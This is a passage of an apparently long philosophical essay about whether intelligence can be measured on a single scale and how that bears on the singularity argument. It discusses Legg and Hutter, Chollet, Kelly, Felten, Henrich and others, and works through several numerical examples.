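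Prediction does not have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a bad reference machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors. The predictor sees its mistakes and learns from them, but an agent that expects ruin if it breaks the rule never breaks it, so it never learns whether ruin would follow.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than another in every environment, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. An agent that was better in every environment would also have been better on every machine.

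These machines are contrived, and the proofs do not show that ordinary ones would give Deep Blue different rankings. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that excludes the contrived ones. Somebody must therefore choose a reference machine before universal intelligence can provide the ranking that the singularity argument needs.

### Why nobody can compute the score, and why it has a ceiling

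Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that describes the environment, which means checking all the shorter ones. Some of them run forever, and no general method can distinguish a program that will never finish from one that has not finished yet. So K has a definite value, but no procedure can compute it for every environment.

Approximations are possible. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments, and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a practical version. An earlier test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo uses letter sequences with a calculated complexity, and people have taken it. Continuing "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and continuing "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of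 12. (The answers are m and g.)

The score cannot exceed 1, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. Even AIXI scores below 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

Once the reference machine is fixed, doubling the score means doubling the weighted reward, so "twice as intelligent" has a meaning here that it lacks for IQ. But Chalmers's illustrative superintelligence, with 100 times human intelligence, is possible on this scale only if humans score below 0.01. Nobody knows what humans score. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online forum post, suggests that the score would be very low, since people would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program does.

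### Hutter on bounded intelligence and speed

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considered how an upper limit on intelligence would affect the singularity. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, an intelligence explosion would be impossible, because perfect play exists and is easy to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end of the game takes far too much computation, so in a chess world agents could keep improving without reaching the maximum.

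Suppose that the intelligence of chess programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. There is no explosion on this scale, but if we replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), a program at 0.5 scores 2, one at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and the score becomes infinite at the end of the year. Hutter regards this as a mathematical singularity without a real intelligence explosion, and finds the original scale more plausible because an extra 0.001 makes a program only a tiny bit better.

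In a society of agents close to the ceiling of intelligence, a tiny advantage might still decide who survives and who gets to transform the universe, much as a split second can decide a race. Hutter calls the comparison with sport weak, but the point is a good one, and it means that a limit on intelligence need not be a limit on power. He also doubts that humans are anywhere near the ceiling, though he can't rule it out.

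Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing power a speed explosion, and it need not make anyone more intelligent. He imagines a society of simulated minds whose computers get faster. If the minds and their simulated world speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation, but they have less new information to think about. If only their surroundings speed up, they make better-informed decisions with less thought. If the extra computing power is used to run more minds, society may produce inventions faster, but no individual becomes more intelligent.

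To outsiders, the simulated society would become too fast to follow and might eventually look like random noise. An explosion could therefore happen without anyone inside or outside the simulation experiencing it as a rise in intelligence. Hutter does not claim that speed and intelligence are entirely separate. Many algorithms find better answers with more time, and AIXI would need infinite computing power to make its perfect decisions.

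### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimisation means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in the agent's preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures it by the share of equally likely outcomes that are at least as good for the agent as the one it achieves. Each halving of that share adds one bit of optimisation power. If only four of 1,024 outcomes are at least that good, the share is 1/256, or eight halvings, so the agent has exerted 8 bits. "Cross-domain" means that the agent can do this in many different fields, and its efficiency is its optimisation power divided by the resources it uses.

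The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* compares a result with what chance would produce. A commenter objected that a program now plays perfect checkers by following fixed steps, which suggests that checkers takes no optimisation. By this measure, the program still exerts many bits of optimisation, because a player who moved at random would almost never do as well.

Bits have equal units and a zero, so they look like the ratio scale needed for talk of exponential growth. But *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that the calculation needs a default, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the number of bits depends on that default. Reaching one of the four best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes is worth 8 bits compared with chance, but only 2 bits compared with an ordinary amateur who would do so a quarter of the time. The measure also has a ceiling, since nobody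 can exert more than 10 bits on these 1,024 outcomes when they are equally likely.

### Chollet's definition as efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by results, because developers can improve a system's results by building in knowledge or giving it unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

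For Chollet, who had already argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, the formula for each task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a solution that worked perfectly during practice needs many changes to work in the test. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8, they score 1 and 0.5. The system that needed less experience counts as twice as intelligent, although both are equally good at the task.

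Chollet defines a system's intelligence as an average over a chosen set of tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. He thinks choosing the tasks is unavoidable and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale. His benchmark, ARC, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from about three examples and applies it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring a talent for one kind of puzzle.

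Legg and Hutter argue that the definition of intelligence should not include how efficiently an agent uses computing resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. Their measure does give higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime.

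The three definitions can therefore give the same system very different ratings:

| | Universal intelligence | Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Chollet's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very low, because it only plays chess | Strong in chess, very low across domains | Very low, because its engineers supplied the skill |
| A gigantic table of prepared answers | High, if it works in enough environments | Strong in many domains, but extremely wasteful | Close to zero, because it learns nothing |
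| A trained program that no longer learns | High, if it works in enough environments | High, if it works in many domains at low cost | None of its own, because the intelligence was in the training process |

The last row is awkward for Chollet's definition, because people do call such programs intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) avoids the problem by separating the abilities a program has from its efficiency at acquiring new ones. A program that has stopped learning has zero efficiency, but it still has the abilities it acquired.

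The singularity argument seems to depend more on what a machine can do than on how efficiently it learned to do it. A machine that designs better machines is just as useful if it needed enormous amounts of data to learn how. Efficiency becomes important when there is little to practise on, as could easily be the case for a designer working on a new kind of mind.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

All three definitions assume that one agent can do well in many environments. A 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready seems to rule this out. It states that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

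A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, and each contains a prize or is empty. Anna and Ben both open box 1 first and then get one more try. Anna opens box 2 if she found a prize and box 3 if she didn't. Ben does the opposite. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and Anna and Ben each find a prize on the second try in four of them. But suppose prizes come in clumps, as berries do, so that the middle box never differs from both of its neighbours. That leaves six arrangements, and Anna finds a prize on the second try in four of them, while Ben does in two.

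Some critics concluded from the theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it weights all problems equally, while their measure gives more weight to simple environments. Chollet makes a similar point about the actual world, whose laws of physics make it a very special environment. A general learner doesn't have to succeed in every conceivable world, only to exploit the regularities of this one, as Anna does with the clumps.

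I think this reply succeeds against the theorem, but it makes intelligence depend on a good match between the learner and the world.

 

Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is itself an assumption about that match. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Agents with built-in knowledge can also outperform more general ones. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), agents that start out knowing a good deal about Earth do better here than AIXI, which nobody would trust to drive them.

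Human intelligence also depends on such a match. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but not in four. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have publicly disagreed about whether to call it general.

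A weaker relative of the theorem might still cause trouble, because generalists could be possible but much worse than specialists. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, which are multiplied to give a system's power. If an all-rounder scoring 10, 10 and 10 costs as much to build as a specialist scoring 100, 5 and 5, the specialist is the better choice, because its power is 2,500 and the all-rounder's is 1,000. These numbers are invented, and human beings are the best evidence against them. As one commenter pointed out, people can specialise in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced a specialist. The post's author replied that people took a long time to get that far and built on what earlier generations had learned.

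## The case that no single scale of intelligence exists

Pluralists about intelligence hold that minds have many abilities, that different kinds of mind have them in very different proportions, and that there is no correct way to weight them. On this view, "more intelligent" has no single meaning, just as "a better tool" has none. If pluralists are right, the singularity argument is wrong to assume that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

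### Gardner's separate intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner gave the idea of multiple intelligences its most popular form in *Frames of Mind* (1983), which lists seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily, understanding other people, and understanding oneself. He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other patterns in nature. Much of his case rests on evidence that abilities can vary independently. A stroke can take away speech and leave musical skill intact, and some people with severe disabilities draw or calculate brilliantly. Gardner concluded that people have no general mechanism for processing information, only a readiness for certain kinds of mental work.

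But abilities that can be lost separately can still go together across people. A person can lose an arm and keep both legs, yet people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. Beth Visser and colleagues tested Gardner's theory in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, spatial ability, understanding of nature and understanding of other people shared a large general factor, while the musical, bodily and self-knowledge tests had weaker links to it. Gardner's list is therefore a reasonable description of what minds do, but a poor guide to how people differ. These results are only about humans, so someone who thinks machine intelligence has no single scale can accept all of them.

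### Kelly's attack on the ladder

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, applied pluralism to machines in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He compares the usual picture of intelligence, a line from small animals through geniuses to machines, with the old belief in a ladder of evolution. The ancestors of today's bacteria and cockroaches have reproduced successfully for as long as ours have, so they do not rank below us. Kelly thinks intelligence has no single ranking either, and challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, a parrot, a gorilla and an octopus, which nobody knows how to do. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than a person in most other ways. The general factor that Reader and colleagues found across 62 primate species suggests a rough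 order among close relatives, but it does not show where an octopus would rank.

Kelly infers that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects many kinds of new minds that exceed us in some respects, but predicts that none will do everything better than we do, because an engineer cannot optimise every dimension at once. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outperform people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine outperforms an average person at every physical task.

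The prediction does not follow from the number of dimensions. Trade-offs limit what an engineer can do with a given set of resources and technology. A phone takes worse pictures than a good camera of the same year, but better ones than the digital cameras of 1995, and it also outperforms the pocket calculators and music players of that time. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but a machine can use more power.

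Kelly also asked AI experts for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially. They had none, and agreed that nobody had a metric for intelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil answered that AI advances one level at a time, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation. Kelly took this to mean that effort was growing exponentially while results grew linearly, which is almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. But counting in levels is a choice of scale, and Kurzweil gave no reason to think the levels are evenly spaced.

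### Strange intelligence and the choice of weights

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They deny that anyone can reduce intelligence in this sense to one number without arbitrary choices. To get a score, somebody has to divide mental work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, and choose a way to combine the results. If one set of choices gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be another set that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

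Invented scores for three abilities show how much depends on the weights:

| | Writing | Maths | Handiwork | Average, equal weights | Average, handiwork counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 56.3 |
| Person | 60 | 50 | 80 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| Imagined later machine | 96 | 92 | 85 | 91.0 | 89.5 |

The language model scores higher than the person under equal weights and lower under the other weightings. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem, because the choice of reference machine determines how much each environment counts.

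Using humans as the standard does not solve the problem, because "human-level" is vague and its meaning keeps changing. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called the current models AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. The standard also flatters us, since we can carry out our plans only in a narrow range of places, which excludes the deep sea and interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that faulting a language model for failing in the desert without a power source would be as unfair as a dolphin faulting us for how we do in the water.

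Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and that of AI "strange intelligence", because AI can combine superhuman skill with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Some programs that recognise images very reliably will misread a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear picture, in which frogs are smarter than nematodes, cats smarter than frogs, and so on up to humans. An absurd mistake, which might place a program far below us on that scale, is for them a blind spot like those that optical illusions reveal in people. Success on a single test also proves little about a program's overall intelligence. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but any link between those scores and wider abilities was found in people and may not hold for the models.

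The same reasoning applies to headlines about AI reaching the human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already had human-level intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objected that this phrase covers a "grab bag of abilities", so the claim is true in one sense and false in another.

The argument about weights is convincing against any exact score, but much less so against rough comparisons, because the choice of weighting hardly matters when nearly all reasonable weightings agree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

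### LeCun, Hassabis and whether people are general

In December 2025, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun attacked the idea of general intelligence on a podcast, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search the possible moves.

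Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Computer scientists call such systems Turing machines, and Hassabis said that brains and today's large AI models are approximately that. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying it was amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

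LeCun and three co-authors responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people are general in either of Hassabis's senses. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, it has finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

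The rules a brain could learn are a tiny sliver of all possible rules. A rule that turns the answers to five yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no has to cover 32 cases, so there are 2^32 such rules, or about 4.3 billion. With ten questions there are 2^1024, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With 60 questions, most rules have no description much shorter than a table of about a billion billion entries, which no brain could learn.

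But nobody would want to learn most of these rules, because nearly all of them are patternless, so being unable to learn them is hardly a handicap. Hassabis's theoretical point has the opposite weakness, because it sets too low a standard for generality. A 1980s home computer could also run any learning program if it had unlimited time and memory, so generality in this sense hardly distinguishes people from very simple machines. His remark about inventing chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have done with the limited time and memory they have. It shows breadth across tasks that evolution never prepared us for, though it doesn't show how much of that breadth comes from individual brains.

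### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to give up AGI as its goal. They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. Then they ask whether each definition is feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment. Definitions that refer to human abilities are inconsistent, because they call a specialised set of abilities general.

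Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that no human can do. Its measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but it drops the word "general" and human intelligence as the benchmark.

The authors argue that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones, and that one system should not be built to do unrelated tasks. A system with finite energy has less for each task as it takes on more, and training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at some of them. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem.

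The energy argument assumes that what a system learns for one task does not help with the next, but the paper acknowledges that it can help when the tasks share a common structure. The paper also allows that a broad system might match the specialists by containing specialised parts and sending each task to the right one. Seen from outside, such a system would still be a single machine that does everything well.

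The problem of weights also applies to SAI. A system may learn languages quickly and surgery slowly, so comparing two systems by their learning speed requires deciding which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", a term they leave to others to define.

### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) separates three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do well on a wide range of tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that a real inner property called intelligence produces the success (realism). The paper proposes keeping only generality, whereas LeCun's group would drop generality and keep a kind of intelligence. Part of the paper's evidence is that models with higher scores on ARC,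 Chollet's puzzle benchmark, do not always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

They illustrate the difference with engineers who build robots to play sports. One prepares a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. A second looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one that fits all three games. A third succeeds by optimising for all three together. The story is a little unfair, because only the third engineer trains a robot for polo from the start without also requiring it to fit a theory of athletic ability.

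Formally, the generality of a model M is its expected performance over tasks:

*E*(M) = the average of *f*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*t*) is the model's performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is a probability distribution over how often each task comes up. *Q* is therefore another set of weights. It favours the language model in the table above if most of the tasks are writing, and the person if most are carpentry.

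Dhar and colleagues also see that an average hides too much, since one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They add a measure of how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. As it stands, this formula can give the less capable system a higher score. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.46, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 4 scores about 0.43. The measure describes how predictable a system's successes are, and cannot be used to rank systems by ability.

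Critics of realism about intelligence argue that an inner property adds nothing to the record of what a model can do. It would add something if it predicted success on tasks that nobody has tried yet, as *g* does to some extent for people. We need evidence from machines' test scores to tell whether they have anything similar.

### A concept with a history of ranking people

Some critics distrust the single scale because of how people have used it. The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his test of 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. American psychologists soon used such tests to rank whole populations, and cited the results to argue for restricting immigration and sterilising people with low scores. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) the biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected both to treating intelligence as a single thing in the head and to using one number to rank people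 by worth. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, praised Kelly's essay for attacking the same habit of treating intelligence as a thing, which Marxists used to call "false reification".

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, extended the criticism to AI in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He argues that men claimed a right to rule women, and Europeans a right to rule their colonies, on the grounds that they were more intelligent. People raised on the idea that the more intelligent should rule may then fear that a more intelligent machine will rule them.

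This history does not show that the concept is false. Scores on mental tests correlate whatever the testers wanted, and people with bad motives can still measure accurately. Gould accused the nineteenth-century doctor Samuel Morton, who believed in a hierarchy of races, of unconsciously distorting his measurements of skulls. When anthropologists remeasured many of the same skulls in 2011, they found that Morton's figures were mostly accurate. Gould's objection to treating a factor as a thing is a separate argument that depends on the evidence about *g*.

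The history matters more for the choice of weights. No experiment can decide whether algebra should count for more than calming a frightened child, so the people who design the scale can easily favour their own strengths. Cave's account may also explain why many people find it obvious that intelligence brings power, but it does not show that they are wrong.

### Ahead on every dimension that matters

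In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten accepted for the sake of argument Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions, but replied that one mind could still be smarter than another. His example was playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and is therefore a far better player.

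Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. One system ranks above another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If each system is better than the other on some dimension, neither ranks above the other. A system that leads on every dimension has the higher average however the dimensions are weighted, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection does not apply in that case. In the table of invented scores, the later machine outranks the person, but neither the language model nor the person outranks the other.

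A partial order can rank more minds against each other when their abilities are positively correlated, even if the correlations have no single cause. Suppose two people differ in ten abilities that vary independently. The chance that one of them leads in all ten is 1 in 512. If the abilities follow bell curves and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 2 in 11.

One commenter on Felten's post objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder but not those of intelligence. This is a serious objection, because the more finely we divide intelligence, the more likely it is that the weaker party is ahead in at least one part. If we count every computable environment as a dimension, no agent outranks another, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than another in all of them. The reply therefore works only with a limited list of dimensions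 that matter.

For a comparison with people, the list of tasks can be what people do. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does this. Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI in almost the same way, except that the machine may have to learn each task first. LeCun's doubts about general intelligence are therefore no reason to think machines can't surpass us. He called human intelligence "not generalized at all" in the same talk in which he said human-level machines are possible, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. TNW (2024) quotes his prediction that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence. If anything, his chess example makes this easier to believe. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is weak compared with programs that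 are not especially hard to write, so the best human performance can be far below what is possible.

Other parts of the singularity story need a single scale. Without one, there is no moment at which AI reaches the human level. Felten expects machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, and they could be superhuman in many of them for years before they catch up in the last. Chalmers's definition of AI++ requires comparing the sizes of the gaps between minds, which a partial order does not allow. The claim that intelligence will grow exponentially fails for the same reason. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, a graph of such growth needs a linear order of intelligence on its vertical axis. A single ability might still grow exponentially if it has a suitable scale of its own, as calculating speed does.

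How dangerous a machine is does not depend on how its intelligence ranks. A machine that could break into any computer and persuade almost anyone to do almost anything might be very powerful even if it could not fold a shirt. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls a system with this mix of superhuman strengths and subhuman weaknesses a "savant system". She warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that systems with uneven abilities are much more likely than one that outperforms humans at virtually everything.

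## The case that human power comes from culture and tools

People have had brains of roughly the present size for well over 100,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they lived by hunting and gathering. Cities, vaccines and aircraft are recent. Some critics of the singularity argument conclude that human power comes from knowledge built up over generations and from cooperation among large numbers of people. If they are right, a machine with a better brain than ours would not gain much power from the brain alone, but the argument requires that it would.

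### Henrich on cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the fullest account in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He attributes human power to cumulative culture, a stock of knowledge and skills that each generation learns from the last and adds to, until it contains far more than anyone could work out alone. His examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but their way of preparing it removed most of the danger. Burke and Wills ate it without following the full procedure, kept getting weaker, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

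Henrich also has a simple model of why well-connected groups end up with better tools. A "genius" has a 10% chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, and a "butterfly" has a 0.1% chance. But geniuses have one friend each, while butterflies have ten, and anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend. If *p* is the share of geniuses who end up with the invention, and *q* the share of butterflies, then

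*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *p*/2  
*q* = 0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − (1 − *q*/2)^10)

The first term in each equation covers those who come up with the invention themselves, and the second covers those who learn it. The solutions are 18% for the geniuses and 99.9% for the butterflies, even though a butterfly is a hundred times worse at inventing.

The model measures how many people have an invention, not how often people invent it. In each generation, about 100 in 1,000 geniuses make the invention independently, compared with one in 1,000 butterflies. If the geniuses had ten friends each, 99.9% of them would also end up with the invention. So the model is a good argument that clever people will still have few tools if they don't learn from each other, but it gives no reason to think cleverness is useless to people who do.

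Henrich's most disputed evidence comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Henrich thinks the population was too small to maintain complex skills. Some archaeologists reply that the Tasmanians may have stopped because they had better uses for their time.

### Chollet and Heylighen on the brain in a jar

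Chollet turned this view against the singularity in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing, other people and their tools. Improving only the brain would help as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have learned to read. Chollet says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence, and that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world today. He concludes that it will take a whole civilisation to create superhuman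 AI, and that a single such AI could not build a better one by itself, just as a single person could not.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen had made a related objection in 2012, in a reply to Chalmers called *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. He holds that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange with the world through the senses and the body, so a program confined to a computer could not develop it. He does expect superhuman intelligence to emerge, but from a "global brain", a network of people, computers and other technology. This is close to the second of Vinge's four routes.

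The wild children are weak evidence because records of such cases are poor and some of the children may have had disabilities from birth. Yudkowsky adds that the brain's visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, yet nobody thinks the light contains the instructions for seeing. Human brains could evolve to depend on both light and other people because both were reliably present. This dependence doesn't show how much of human reasoning is stored in culture, or whether an engineer would have to build a machine with the same dependence.

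### Techne and power

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a distinction useful to the critics. It reserves "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and uses the Greek word "techne" for a wider ability to solve problems, including with technology. A surgeon is equally intelligent in a modern hospital or with only a pocketknife, but has far more techne in the hospital. Human techne has improved a great deal over historical time, while intelligence has changed little.

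Jebari and Lundborg also observe that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They infer that machines would overtake the worst-equipped people long before the best-equipped, and that human organisations could keep control in the meantime. This follows only if machines move through the human range slowly. People differ hugely in how well they play Go, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to a vastly superhuman level in three days, without studying any human games. Go is an especially easy case, though, because a program can easily practise by playing millions of games against itself, which isn't possible for a task like running a hospital.

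In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose focusing on power, the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. They think intelligence is poorly defined, especially when comparing species, and that power is what matters. Humans gained that power through technology. In their newsletter of the same name, they write that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools rather than our biology. AI is one of those tools, so better AI can make people more capable too. They also expect many of the limits on an AI's power to be external, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

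In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that human ability is limited by different things in different tasks, and that most tasks are not like chess. In chess the limit is computation, so a faster machine wins easily. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet, and no amount of thought can replace a trial that shows whether a drug works.

The best-known response is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, which imagines an intelligence explosion. The paper answers the complaint about definitions much as Alexander's comparison with strength does, by pointing out that nobody needs an exact scale to see that Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. But this doesn't address the point about power, since Mozart would have written no operas in a society without instruments or musical notation. To that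 point, the paper replies that an AI able to improve itself could then help to remove the outside obstacles too, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

A definition of intelligence can also hide the difference between intelligence and power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes once defining intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as success at goals across many domains. Patel now says that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter could answer that Stalin's career was only one environment among many. But under a loose reading, intelligence brings power by definition. Patel argues that real power depends mostly on having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, died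 poor, but many people like him helped to make Britain powerful.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

If power belongs mostly to groups, it matters whether a group's ability depends on how intelligent its members are. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a group version of *g*. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor explained 43% of the variance. This factor, which Woolley called collective intelligence, correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups where no one did most of the talking. In the first study it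 also predicted how well a group played checkers against a computer, but the members' average intelligence did not.

Others had trouble finding the same thing. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis reported in 2016 that no such factor appeared in groups that worked together by computer. The next year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the support for a general factor was weak, partly because a few groups that make no effort can produce positive correlations by doing badly at everything. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta traced about 80% of the differences they found between groups to the members' own IQs. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies, covering 1,356 groups and more than 5,000 people. They found good support for the factor, and found that the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual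 skill did.

The size of the pooled sample makes it hard to dismiss the factor altogether, but Woolley's own team supplied much of the evidence, and the claim that individual intelligence hardly matters looks doubtful after Bates and Gupta. Groups of strangers who spend a few hours on puzzles also have no time to build up a culture, so the studies provide evidence about how well people coordinate but very little about what a civilisation can do.

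Yudkowsky cites a larger contest, a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of strong young players. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech passes so little information between them. That is a fair point about adding more brains to a problem, but Kasparov had learned from centuries of recorded chess, so his win is no evidence that a brain can do without culture.

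### What the same culture does for a chimpanzee

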